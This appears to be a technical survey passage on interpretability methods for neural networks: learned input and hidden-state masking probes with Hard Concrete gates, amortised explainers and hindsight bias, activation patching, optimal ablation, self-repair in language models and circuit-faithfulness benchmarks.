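The paper describes the input to the voting networks in two ways. In the main text, the network for layer $l$ receives all the hidden states up to that layer, $h^{(0)}, \dots, h^{(l)}$. In the version used in the experiments, which the appendix describes, the vote on token $i$ depends only on its embedding $x_i$ and the hidden state $h_i^{(l)}$ at the same position. A footnote adds that the released code used other architectures too, with much the same results. Because the restricted version takes input from only one position,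 when it drops "dull", the evidence was at the position of "dull", and attention must have brought any information about the other words there.

### The objective and its gates

No one can label in advance which tokens a model will turn out not to need, so the probe learns from the outputs. If $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the number of tokens with $z_i \neq 0$, training looks for the parameters $\phi$ of the voting networks and the baseline $b$ that solve

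$$\min_{\phi,\,b}\ \sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}} \mathcal{L}_0(\phi,b\mid x)\quad\text{such that}\quad D[y\,\|\,\hat y]\le \delta\ \text{ for all } x\in\mathcal{D}$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the training set, $D$ measures how far apart the two outputs are, and $\delta$ is the permitted difference. A problem with such a constraint is very hard to solve directly. De Cao and colleagues convert the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda \ge 0$, called a Lagrange multiplier:

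$$\max_{\lambda}\ \min_{\phi,\,b}\ \sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}} \Big[\mathcal{L}_0(\phi,b\mid x)+\lambda\big(D[y\,\|\,\hat y]-\delta\big)\Big]$$

While the outputs differ by more than $\delta$, training raises $\lambda$, which increases the penalty for the difference and causes the probe to keep more tokens. Once the difference is smaller than $\delta$, $\lambda$ falls and the probe can drop more. Because all examples share one $\lambda$, this limits the average difference but not the difference on each example.

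The limit is also fairly loose. For BERT, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and $\delta$ is 0.5 for sentiment and 1 for question answering. In a classifier with two labels, the probability of the predicted label could fall from 90% to 45% at a divergence of about 0.45, so even an input within the limit may get a different label. Whether masking preserves a model's predictions therefore needs to be checked after training.

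Another obstacle is that the number of kept tokens changes in whole steps, while gradient descent requires small changes in the parameters to cause small changes in the objective. A gate with values between 0 and 1 would solve this, but later layers might amplify a token that has been multiplied by 0.01, so only a gate of exactly zero guarantees that no information about the token gets through.

De Cao and colleagues took their solution from work on removing superfluous weights from neural networks. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, introduced random gates that follow what they call the Hard Concrete distribution. To set a gate, one draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

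$$s=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u-\log(1-u)+\gamma}{\tau}\right),\qquad v=\min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ s\,(r-l')+l')\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The voting network outputs $\gamma$, and a higher $\gamma$ makes the token more likely to be kept. $\tau$ controls how strongly the values of $s$ cluster near 0 and 1. The second formula stretches $s$ to the range from $l'$ to $r$, then clips the result to between 0 and 1. De Cao and colleagues set $\tau = 0.2$, $l' = -0.2$ and $r = 1$, so any $s$ below one sixth gives a gate of exactly zero. With $\gamma = 0$, drawing $u = 0.3$ gives $s \approx 0.01$ and a gate of zero, while $u = 0.7$ gives $s \approx 0.99$ and a gate of about 0.98.

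A single gate still switches abruptly, but its chance of being non-zero changes smoothly with $\gamma$:

$$P(v\neq 0)=\sigma\!\left(\gamma-\tau\log\frac{-l'}{r}\right)$$

With these settings, a gate has a 58% chance of being non-zero at $\gamma = 0$ and a chance below 1% at $\gamma = -5$. Training minimises the expected number of non-zero gates, which has a usable gradient. Each gate starts with a more than 99% chance of being non-zero, so the probe begins with nearly intact inputs and gradually learns what it can remove. After training, a token's score is the probability that its gate $z_i$ is non-zero.

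De Cao and colleagues tested how often optimising such gates finds the best possible mask, using a small recurrent sentiment classifier. They limited the test to sentences of up to 25 words, for which they could identify the best masks by exhaustive search. They switched off the part that reads hidden states and optimised the gates separately for each sentence. This method found an optimal mask for 33% of the sentences, compared with 9% for REINFORCE, an older technique that samples on-off masks and makes the successful ones more likely.

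### What the probe finds in the counting model

At the embedding layer, the probe gives the same score to every digit in the sequence. One layer later, it gives equal scores to all occurrences of the two queried digits and discards the rest. De Cao and colleagues saw this across the whole test set.

The embedding of a 3, like that of "dull" in the film review, contains no information about its context. The feed-forward layer combines each digit with the query, after which the probe can separate the digits that matter from those that don't.

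The architecture also explains why the probe does not reduce the input to a single 8, as erasure does. The feed-forward layer receives no information about position, so all the 8s in a sequence have identical hidden states and the probe must treat them alike. The probe cannot drop all the 1s either. The state at a 1 is the same whether the sequence has more 8s or more 1s, so a rule that dropped it would produce wrong answers in many sequences with more 1s. Erasure can drop the 1s only because it is applied after the answer is known.

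In this model the result follows almost directly from the design, so the experiment tests the probe rather than revealing something new about the network. The test is still useful because several established methods fail it. The principle also allows a probe to drop some queried digits at some depths. If the first six of ten digits are all 8s, no later digit can change the answer, and the recurrent network's running state may well encode that lead. A probe that read the running state could then drop the remaining digits using only information already available to the model.

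Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues (2023) repeated the idea with images in *VISION DIFFMASK*. They trained a vision transformer to count the red patches in a 3 × 3 grid, which it did with 100% accuracy, and then applied a version of the input-mask probe with the same product of votes and a learned baseline. This task has two possible true explanations, because the model could count the red patches or count the others and subtract from nine. The probe always kept one of these two sets of patches, whereas three other methods sometimes kept neither. The evidence is a little weaker than in the digit task, because they inferred the acceptable explanations from the task without inspecting the hidden states.

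Their experiments on photographs also show a limitation of the scores. The scores end up close to 0 or 1, so they do not rank the patches that the probe keeps. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the probe did better than three other methods when the experimenters removed the least relevant patches first, but two of the three did better than the probe when they removed the most relevant patches first.

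### Training on many examples, without access to later layers

Two features protect the probe against hindsight bias. It is amortised, meaning that one set of voting networks learns from many examples and then explains new ones, and the votes at each layer depend only on what the model has computed by that layer. Schlichtkrull and colleagues state both conditions in their work on graph neural networks, which pass messages along the edges of a graph. Their method, GraphMask, uses a message and the states at the two ends of its edge to predict whether the network needs that message.

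The method was tested on a graph version of the counting task. Each graph has a central node with 6 to 12 coloured edges, and the network must decide whether one colour is more common than another. A faithful explanation keeps all edges of the two queried colours. The table gives precision, the share of kept edges that belong in the explanation, and recall, the share of the explanation's edges that the method kept.

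| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Exact erasure | 100.0% | 16.7% |
| GraphMask, optimised for each example | 96.7% | 26.2% |
| GraphMask, amortised | 98.8% | 100.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3% | 93.5% |

The two versions of GraphMask have the same goal and the same kind of gates, but amortisation raises recall from 26.2% to 100%. This is strong evidence that choosing a mask separately for each example causes most of the low recall. Integrated gradients do quite well, but only with a cut-off that Schlichtkrull and colleagues tuned on data with known explanations, and such data does not exist for real models.

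A graph network for question answering gave a similar result. Without amortisation, 0.4% of the edges that GraphMask kept were in the bottom layer and 91.0% were in the top layer. With amortisation, about half were in the bottom layer. Schlichtkrull and colleagues also removed each layer's messages in turn. Accuracy fell by 26% without the bottom layer and by 7% without the top one, so the explanations optimised for single examples included almost no edges from the layer the network depends on most.

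The baseline, like the gates, has to be amortised, meaning learned across many examples. In an ablation on BERT, De Cao and colleagues fitted both to one example at a time and found that the probe for hidden states masked everything. A baseline fitted to a single example can produce that example's output on its own.

Amortisation is not enough if the predictor has access to later layers. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) explains image classifiers by adding noise at an intermediate layer. It replaces the layer's vectors $R$ with $\lambda R + (1-\lambda)\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\lambda$, here a mask with values between 0 and 1, sets how much of each entry is kept. The mask should let through as little information as possible while still letting the network predict the correct label. The paper's Per-Sample Bottleneck optimises a new mask for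 each image, while its Readout Bottleneck instead trains a second network on many images to predict the mask.

The Per-Sample version has the benefit of hindsight, because its optimisation uses the correct label and removes evidence for other labels. ResNet-50, one of their classifiers, labels 76.0% of the test images correctly without masks and 98.4% with Per-Sample masks at the setting they preferred. The masks therefore can't be a faithful account of how the network arrived at its original predictions, many of which were wrong. With the Readout Bottleneck at the same setting, accuracy is 66.0%.

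The Readout Bottleneck is amortised, like the input-mask probe, but it uses much more of the model. In ResNet-50 it masks an early layer using vectors from that layer, several later ones and the final layer, which produces the classification. De Cao and colleagues object that this reintroduces hindsight. In the counting task, a predictor with access to the final answer could learn to drop all the 1s whenever the answer is "yes". The objection is sound in principle, but their counting and question-answering experiments used the Per-Sample version, so they do not measure how much harm access to later layers does in practice.

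Schulz and colleagues do not draw the faulty inference from their masks. They guarantee only that the network does not need a region that scores zero, and they add that its information "might still be used when no noise is added". They recommend the Per-Sample version over the Readout version because it does better on their benchmarks. On one benchmark with ResNet-50, the share of top-scoring pixels inside a box around the object was 0.620 for Per-Sample and 0.484 for Readout. But people drew those boxes, so this benchmark measures plausibility, and a method can score higher on it while becoming less faithful.

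For some purposes access to all layers does no harm. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, amortise mainly to save compute. Their method, AT2, removes random parts of many prompts and measures how the probability of a language model's response changes. From this it learns one coefficient for each attention head, and it then scores any part of a new prompt as the weighted sum of the attention it received:

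$$\text{score}(s)=\sum_{l}\sum_{h}\theta_{lh}\,\mathrm{Attn}_{lh}(s)$$

where $\mathrm{Attn}_{lh}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ paid to part $s$ while the model wrote its response. The scores are about as accurate as those of methods that run many removals for every new prompt. They estimate input relevance, for which attention from any layer is fair evidence, but they can't reveal at what depth the model's states began to show that a passage was superfluous.

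Amortised explainers can also mislead when they train two networks together, one to select parts of the input and one to predict the label from the selection. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that the selector can learn to classify the input itself and encode its predicted label in the choice of what to keep. With one such method, a single pixel per image was enough to identify handwritten digits with 96% accuracy, because the pixel's position encoded the digit. Such methods may also omit an input whose only role is to determine which other inputs matter, such as the query in the counting task. If the selector always kept exactly the queried digits, a predictor trained with it could often do without the query.

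The input-mask probe leaves the explained model unchanged, so no second network can learn to decode its masks. It still uses baselines unlike the model's training data, a problem Jethani and colleagues also raise. Learning the baseline may reduce this problem, since training favours a replacement vector that changes the output little.

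## What it means for a hidden state to be useful

A hidden state is useful to the extent that the output changes when one overwrites that state alone and recomputes the layers above it. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define this intervention for any internal part of a model. With $b$ as the baseline vector, the usefulness of the state at position $i$ after layer $l$ is

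$$U_i^{(l)} = f(x) - f\big(x;\ h_i^{(l)} \leftarrow b\big)$$

The model loses only this one vector. Information that attention has already copied from position $i$ to other positions stays there, and the layers above may bring some of it back. If $b$ replaces the state at [SEP] after layer 6, attention in layer 7 can again collect information about "dull" at position 7. A value near zero therefore does not show that the later layers ignored the vector, so hindsight bias is a risk here too.

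### A word and a full stop

Suppose a text has two positions, one for a word and one for a full stop, and each embedding is a single number, $x_w = 2$ for the word and $x_s = 1$ for the full stop. Layer 1 puts the word's value at both positions, so $h_w = x_w$ and $h_s = x_w$, and nothing remains of the full stop's own value. The output is

$$y = 0.3\,h_w + 0.7\,h_s = 0.6 + 1.4 = 2$$

If the baseline is now 0 everywhere, erasing the word's token sets both states and the output to 0. Erasing the full stop's token changes neither state. Erasing the state $h_w$ leaves an output of 1.4, and erasing $h_s$ leaves 0.6.

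| Position | Cost of erasing the token | Cost of erasing the layer-1 state |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 2 | 0.6 |
| Full stop | 0 | 1.4 |

The full stop is irrelevant as an input, but the hidden state at its position is the more useful of the two. Both columns add up to 2 because they divide the same output in different ways.

### How the two measures are related

The chain rule of calculus connects them. A small change in token $j$ can affect the output only by changing the states of layer $l$, so its effect is a sum over those states:

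$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_j} = \sum_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_i^{(l)}}\cdot\frac{\partial h_i^{(l)}}{\partial x_j}$$

The first factor is the output's sensitivity to the state at position $i$, and the second is how strongly that state depends on token $j$. (With vectors instead of single numbers, the first factor is a row of derivatives and the second is a matrix.) Multiplying each term by the token's distance from its baseline gives the amount that token $j$ contributes to the output through state $i$. For the word, this is $0.3 \times 1 \times 2 = 0.6$ through its own position and $0.7 \times 1 \times 2 = 1.4$ through the full stop's. Both amounts are zero for the full stop's token.

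A token's relevance is the sum of the contributions to the output that start at that token, and a hidden state's usefulness is the sum of the contributions that pass through it. A position has low relevance but high usefulness when little of the output's total starts there and much of it passes through.

These sums equal the effects of erasure only because the example is linear. In a real transformer, the chain rule still holds for tiny changes at a given input, but erasing a token or a state is a large change, so the effects need not add up to any particular total.

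At layer 0, a token's relevance and its hidden state's usefulness are the same, because the state $h_i^{(0)}$ is the token's embedding and replacing the token also replaces the state. They would also be the same at higher layers if no information moved between positions. But at the top layer of BERT, only the [CLS] state is useful, whichever tokens the prediction depended on. Usefulness is therefore always specific to a layer, and adding scores from several layers would count the same information once for each layer it passes through.

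McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, describe a network as a structural causal model. The input comes from outside, and a fixed function determines every other variable from earlier ones. Intervening on a variable means cutting its links to its own causes and setting its value by hand. On this reading, tokens are causes and hidden states are mediators, the intermediate steps between causes and the output. The word has a total effect of 2 on the output, and 1.4 of it passes through the hidden state at the full stop's position, even though the full stop's token itself has no effect.

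This reading depends on the choice of baseline. The effect a state mediates is the change in the output when the state takes the value it would have had without the token. In the example, that value is 0, the same as the baseline. If the baseline were $-1$, erasing $h_s$ would lower the output by 2.1, more than the word's whole effect.

### Conductance: dividing the total among the states

Integrated gradients, which average slopes on the way from a baseline input to the actual one, can score hidden states as well as tokens. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, apply the chain rule at every point along the way and call the result conductance. For a single hidden unit $h$, it is

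$$\mathrm{Cond}(h) = \sum_j (x_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\cdot\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

where both slopes belong to the input $b + \alpha(x-b)$. Adding the conductances of a state's entries gives one score for the state. Within a layer, the scores of all the states add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, however curved the function is.

Like integrated gradients on tokens, conductance can give a hidden unit a nonzero score even when the output has levelled off, so its slope at the actual input is zero.

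Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that conductance is integrated gradients computed on the hidden layer itself. On a straight line, $x_j - b_j$ is the rate at which input $j$ changes with $\alpha$. Moving it inside the integral turns the sum over inputs into the rate at which the hidden unit changes:

$$\mathrm{Cond}(h) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\cdot\Big(\sum_j \frac{\partial h}{\partial x_j}\frac{dx_j}{d\alpha}\Big)d\alpha = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\,\frac{dh}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

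A program can approximate this by moving the input in small steps, multiplying the slope at each step by the change in $h$, and adding up the products. As the input moves along a straight line, the hidden states follow whatever curve the network produces. The formula also sets each state's baseline to the value the network computes on the baseline input. In the two-position example both states rise from 0 to 2, so their conductances are $0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$ and $0.7 \times 2 = 1.4$.

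Conductance scores agree fairly well with the effects of removing hidden units. Dhamdhere and colleagues tested this on 100 images, using a classifier with 5,484 filters, which are groups of hidden units that detect one pattern. For the highest-scoring filters, the correlation between a filter's score and the effect of removing it was 0.79. On average, removing 3.7 of the top filters changed the classification. Gradient times activation had a higher correlation, 0.92, but Dhamdhere and colleagues discount this because removing filters one at a time is itself much like measuring a gradient.

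The scores are less reliable for predicting the effect of removing a few parts together. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that the scores for a whole layer add up to the effect of removing it, but the scores for a subset may not add up to the effect of removing that subset. They removed a tenth of the units in a layer of a digit classifier and compared the change with the sum of those units' scores. In the second layer, DeepLIFT, an older and much faster method, made errors 43% smaller than conductance did, although DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function.

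### Activation patching

Conductance estimates usefulness from slopes, whereas activation patching actually replaces the hidden state with a value from another run of the model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains this with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The method is to run the model on the Louvre prompt and store its internal values, then run it on the Colosseum prompt and replace the hidden state at a chosen layer and position with the stored one. If the score for "Rome" falls and the score for "Paris" rises, that state passed on information about which landmark the prompt named.

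The pair of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. Both are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so patching changes the state's information about which landmark it is, but not about the language or the kind of question. With an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt as the source, the same procedure would locate information about the language instead. A state that the model needs in order to predict a place, rather than some other kind of answer, would look useless in the first experiment because both prompts have a place as the answer.

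The direction of the patch determines what it tests. Putting a state from the altered prompt into the original run, called noising, tests whether the original state was necessary for the answer. Putting the original state into the altered run, called denoising, tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer. If the answer depends on two states together, noising either one damages it, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If either state is enough, noising only one doesn't damage the answer, but denoising either one restores it.

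Denoising also makes a late state appear responsible for work that earlier states did. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head brings "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there converts the combination into the answer. Restoring the neuron's output is sufficient to recover the answer, even though the neuron normally depends on the head. They therefore recommend tracing such dependencies with path patching, which passes the replacement to only one later component and leaves the rest of the network with the original value.

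Patching a whole hidden state also moves everything in it at once. In *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that study model internals, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) studied models answering multiple-choice questions and tried to separate the position of the right answer in the list from the letter the model outputs. Swapping the full vector located each one in some layers but did poorly on average. A method that learned to swap only certain directions within the vector separated them in many layers. High usefulness shows that a state matters, but finding out what it contributes takes more selective interventions like this one.

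### Removing information or adding false information

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has "no null value for a component's output", so every experiment that removes an output has to replace it with something. Li and Janson distinguish two ways the replacement can harm the prediction. Deletion is the loss of information about the actual input. Spoofing occurs when the replacement inserts information that is wrong for this input, or that conflicts with the remaining states in a way that did not occur in training.

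In their example, a classifier has two possible inputs and relies on a single component to tell them apart. With no information from that component, a sensible model would give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Inserting the component's value from the other input removes the same information, but it makes the model certain of the wrong label, so the loss is infinite.

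The two-position model illustrates the size of the difference. Suppose the word's value is 2 in half of all texts and 4 in the other half, and we replace only the state at the full stop. Replacing it with zero, a value that never occurs, changes the output by an average squared amount of 4.9. The average squared change is 0.98 if we use a value from a randomly chosen text, and 0.49 if we use the mean, which is 3.

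The mean is the best constant here because the output is a linear function of the state and the cost is a squared difference. Neither holds in general for a transformer. Li and Janson propose searching for the best constant directly:

$$b^* = \arg\min_b\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(x;\ h \leftarrow b),\ f(x)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the altered prediction is from the original. They call this optimal ablation. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage, since the average cost of a random value is never below the cost of the best single value. Any extra damage from zero, mean or resampled values must therefore come from spoofing. Some spoofing may remain even with the best constant, if no possible value means "no information" to the layers above.

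| Replacement | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Zero | The effect of a fixed value that may never occur in the model |
| Mean over many inputs | The loss of whatever distinguishes this input from an average one |
| Value from a random input | The loss of this input's information plus the effect of another input's |
| Value from a matched prompt | The role of the one fact that differs between the prompts |
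| Learned constant | The least damage possible without any information about this input |

Li and Janson compared these replacements on GPT-2 small, with prompts like the one about Mary and John that should end with the name of the person receiving something. They removed each attention head and each MLP in turn. For the median component, the damage from the learned constant was 11.1% of the damage from zero, 17.7% of that from a random input's value and 33.0% of that from the mean. So on this task, most of the damage measured with the usual replacements comes from the replacement itself. The choice of replacement also changes the order of components. Rankings based on the learned constant correlated at 0.907 with those based on matched prompts, compared with 0.590 for rankings based on zero.

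A more realistic replacement can also make a finding look worse. *Through the Looking Glass* kept only the components its method had identified as responsible for a prediction and replaced all the others. The prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros and in 3% when they were resampled values. Zeros inflate the result in this test because they also delete the components that were working against the predicted word. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main experiments with mean values, for the same reason De Cao and colleagues avoided zero. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that variations in the method could lead to different conclusions about the same model.

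De Cao and colleagues also use a learned baseline, and Li and Janson object that it does not remove all information. Li and Janson describe the baseline as a separate vector for each text, but the training objective of De Cao and colleagues uses one baseline for the whole training set. However, an objection Li and Janson raise against later work applies to any probe that uses a state to decide whether to mask it. The decision then depends on the information that masking is supposed to remove, so the final output can depend on it too. Optimal ablation differs because it removes the same part for every input.

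### When removing one state shows too little

Hidden states can duplicate each other, just as two damning words in a review can. If the two-position model's output were $y = \min(2,\ h_w + h_s)$, each state would have a usefulness of zero, even though the word would have a relevance of 2 and would affect the output only through these states. Conductance would split the credit, giving each state a score of 1.

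Averaging along a path does not solve every such case. Let $y = \max(h_1, h_2)$ with $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 1$, and let a third state $h_3 = 1$ have no connection to the output. In the intact model, $h_2$ and $h_3$ have the same value and zero slope, and removing either one leaves the output unchanged. But if $h_1$ is removed, the output depends entirely on $h_2$. Conductance also gives $h_2$ a score of zero if all the states rise from zero in proportion, because $h_1$ is always larger. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a part's activation, slope and removal effect in the intact model may not distinguish a dormant backup from something irrelevant.

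GPT-2 small contains backups of this kind. In the task with Mary and John, three attention heads do most of the copying of the right name to the output. The intact model scores the right name above the wrong one by a margin of 2.57. Removing all three heads changes that margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. When Gong and colleagues removed those eight as well, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects.

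To find such backups, they measure the effect of removing each head twice, once with the main heads present and once with them gone, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. Under this ranking, a randomly chosen backup head outranks a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score taken from the intact model. The method did not find the backups when they first removed three other heads of similar importance instead of the main ones, so someone using it must already know which main components to remove.

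McGrath and colleagues saw compensation on a larger scale in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They compared what each layer adds directly to the score of the predicted word with how far the score falls when they replace the layer's output. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, even though the replacement also disrupts everything that depends on the layer. After they removed one attention layer, a later one contributed more. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. They trained the model without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts during training, so the compensation cannot be a result of training with missing parts.

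Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this compensation, called self-repair, as the change in the correct word's score minus the change in the removed head's direct contribution. If a head contributed 0.5 directly and its removal lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. They found self-repair in models of several sizes and families on ordinary training text, but it varied so much from token to token that no constant correction could turn the measured loss into the head's true contribution. Sometimes the model compensated for very little, and sometimes the correct word's score even rose after the removal.

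Part of the effect comes from how the model scales the final hidden state, and requires no response from later components. Before computing the output, the model divides this vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the division amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this. They examined one head closely, on the tokens to which it contributed most. Replacing the head's output with zero amplified the rest of the vector on all of these tokens, and resampling the output did so on about 91%.

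Other compensating parts seem to have been active all along. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the name-copying task to two heads that normally suppress the name. When the copying heads are gone, these two have less to suppress. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair works this way in general. They had four models judge statements as true or false and found one or two neurons in each that carry more than half of the effect on the verdict. They gradually changed these neurons' signal from its normal strength through zero to the value for a statement with the opposite verdict, instead of deleting the neurons.

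If backups switched on only in an emergency, their contribution should stay flat at first and then jump. It changed along a straight line instead:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal, with 1 for the normal run and $-1$ for the reversed one, and $E_r$ is the contribution of a later component $r$ to the correct verdict. A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means that the component opposes the signal whenever it is present. Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The contribution of one neuron in Gemma-2-9B went from $-2.1$ in the normal run to $+3.9$ under the strongest reversal. A deletion shows only that this opposition has stopped. Zero, mean and resampled replacements each correspond to some value of $\lambda$, but the experimenter doesn't choose that value, and it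 varies from prompt to prompt.

The straight lines are good evidence against an emergency switch for these components. They do not rule out dormant backups elsewhere, because Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood. Also, three of the ten heads they could test in the name-copying task did not follow the law. Under either mechanism, the loss after removing one part can be far smaller than that part's contribution to the original run.

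These experiments removed heads, layers and neurons. Replacing a whole hidden state is more thorough, because it also removes any backup copy of the information that earlier layers stored at the same position. But copies at other positions remain, and later layers can still compensate.

### How well current methods find the parts that matter

If parts can replace one another, the surest test is to remove them in every combination, but $n$ parts have $2^n$ combinations. The practical alternative is to rank the parts, keep the highest-ranked, replace the rest together, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. The first track of MIB does this for the components that build the hidden states, such as heads and MLPs, and for the connections between them, taking each replacement value from a matched prompt. It covers the two-name task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school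 science questions, on models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B.

Mueller and colleagues call a set of kept parts $C$ a circuit. Let $m$ be the margin by which the model prefers the original prompt's answer to the matched prompt's. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$\mathrm{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ means that every part has its replacement value. If the margin is 4 for the full model and $-2$ with everything replaced, a circuit with a margin of 1 scores $3/6 = 0.5$. The benchmark computes this for circuits that keep from 0.1% to 100% of the model. One summary score, the circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the area under the resulting curve, and higher is better. Another is the area between the curve and the value 1, so it penalises circuits that do better than the full model as well as those that do worse. Zero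 is ideal.

Activation patching measures the effect of each connection exactly by testing it separately, but it was not reliably the best method. On the two-name task, its distance from the full model was 0.02 for GPT-2 small but 0.49 for Qwen-2.5 0.5B, where a random ranking got 0.72 and the best method, which estimates the effects with a form of integrated gradients, got 0.01. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain some of the gap. They also note that separate effects may not predict what happens when many connections are removed at once. Information Flow Routes, which did well at finding input tokens in GPT-2 small, did much worse here, and on Llama's version of the two-name task it was slightly worse than chance.

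*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) trains the ranking on the joint replacement itself. It gives each part a score $s$, starting at zero. Every training step draws a random budget $k$, the number of parts to keep, and turns the scores into weights $\sigma(s + c_k)$, with the shift $c_k$ chosen so that the weights add up to $k$. The model then runs with each part set to a weighted blend of its normal value and its value from the matched prompt, and gradient descent adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. For example, with scores of 2, 0 and $-2$, a budget of one part gives weights of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of two gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. A larger budget raises every weight, so the smaller circuits are nested inside the larger ones, like Russian dolls.

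On the benchmark's official leaderboard, which uses a secret test set, Matryoshka Attribution has an average CPR of 5.6, and the runner-up has 1.95. It also leads for every combination of model and task, by 45.9% to 343.0%.

A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means the kept parts favour the right answer much more strongly than the whole model does. This is possible because the margin has no upper limit and a good ranking leaves out parts that work against the answer. CPR therefore rewards finding the parts that promote an answer, and a circuit can score high without reproducing the model's actual computation, which also includes the parts that oppose that answer.

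Arora and colleagues point out another flaw. Half of the area comes from circuits that keep between 50% and 100% of the model, where even a random ranking gains about 0.25. They add a measure called compactness, based on how often the circuit still favors the right answer, with more weight on small circuits. On this measure, their method was the best or close behind integrated gradients, depending on the kind of part. It overtook integrated gradients when training drew small budgets more often, though this lowered its CPR somewhat.

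Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem about complete and linear scores does not apply to Matryoshka Attribution, because training optimises the replacement test directly. However, the method learns only one score per part for a whole task. It can identify the parts that generally matter for choosing between two names, but it gives the same ranking for every prompt. Arora and colleagues suggest training a predictor that would use a model's representations to produce scores for each example.

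## Predicting a hidden state's usefulness from the state itself

Measuring a hidden state's usefulness requires running part of the model again. De Cao and colleagues built a second version of their probe to test whether a small network could predict that usefulness from the hidden state alone.

### The state-mask probe

The state-mask probe works on one layer at a time. At layer $l$, a small network $g^{(l)}$ takes each hidden state and outputs a gate, and a gate of zero replaces the state with a baseline vector:

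$$z_i^{(l)} = g^{(l)}\big(h_i^{(l)}\big), \qquad \hat h_i^{(l)} = z_i^{(l)}\,h_i^{(l)} + \big(1-z_i^{(l)}\big)\,b^{(l)}$$

The layers above $l$ then run again on the altered states. The training objective is the same as for the input-mask probe.

| | Input-mask probe | State-mask probe |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the predictor for position $i$ | The embedding and the hidden state at $i$ | The hidden state at $i$ only |
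| What the baseline replaces | The embedding at $i$ | The hidden state at $i$ after layer $l$ |
| Baseline | One learned vector | One learned vector per layer |
| Part of the model that runs again | All of it | The layers above $l$ |
| Votes from different layers | Multiplied | Kept separate |

The last row follows from what each probe tests. In the input-mask probe, the votes from all layers concern the same token, so one vote to drop it is enough. The states at one position after layers 3 and 8 are different vectors, and either may be useful without the other. Suppose position 7 of the film review holds nothing useful after layer 3, and attention in layer 5 then brings information about "dull" there. If the votes were multiplied, the zero from layer 3 would also make the score after layer 8 zero. De Cao and colleagues therefore use each layer's vote separately, to test whether each state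 predicts its own usefulness. This allows a position's score to rise with depth, which it cannot do in the input-mask probe.

### State scores on the counting task

The counting task, in which a small network decides whether a sequence has, say, more 8s than 1s, has a known explanation at the level of states too. The states of all the 8s and 1s deserve equal weight and the others none. De Cao and colleagues scaled each method's scores to add up to 1 and measured their Jensen–Shannon divergence from this truth. With $p$ for the true weights, $q$ for the method's weights and $m$ for the average of the two, it is

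$$D_{\mathrm{JS}} = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,m)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that do not overlap at all. In the sequence 8, 3, 1, 8, 5, 8, 1, the truth gives 0.2 to each of five states. A method that puts everything on a single 8 has a divergence of 0.42.

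The comparison included the noise-based method of Schulz and colleagues and another from Guan and colleagues (2019).

| Method | Average divergence from the truth |
|---|---|
| Exact erasure | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.27 |
| Guan and colleagues | 0.24 |
| Schulz and colleagues | 0.18 |
| State-mask probe | 0.00 |

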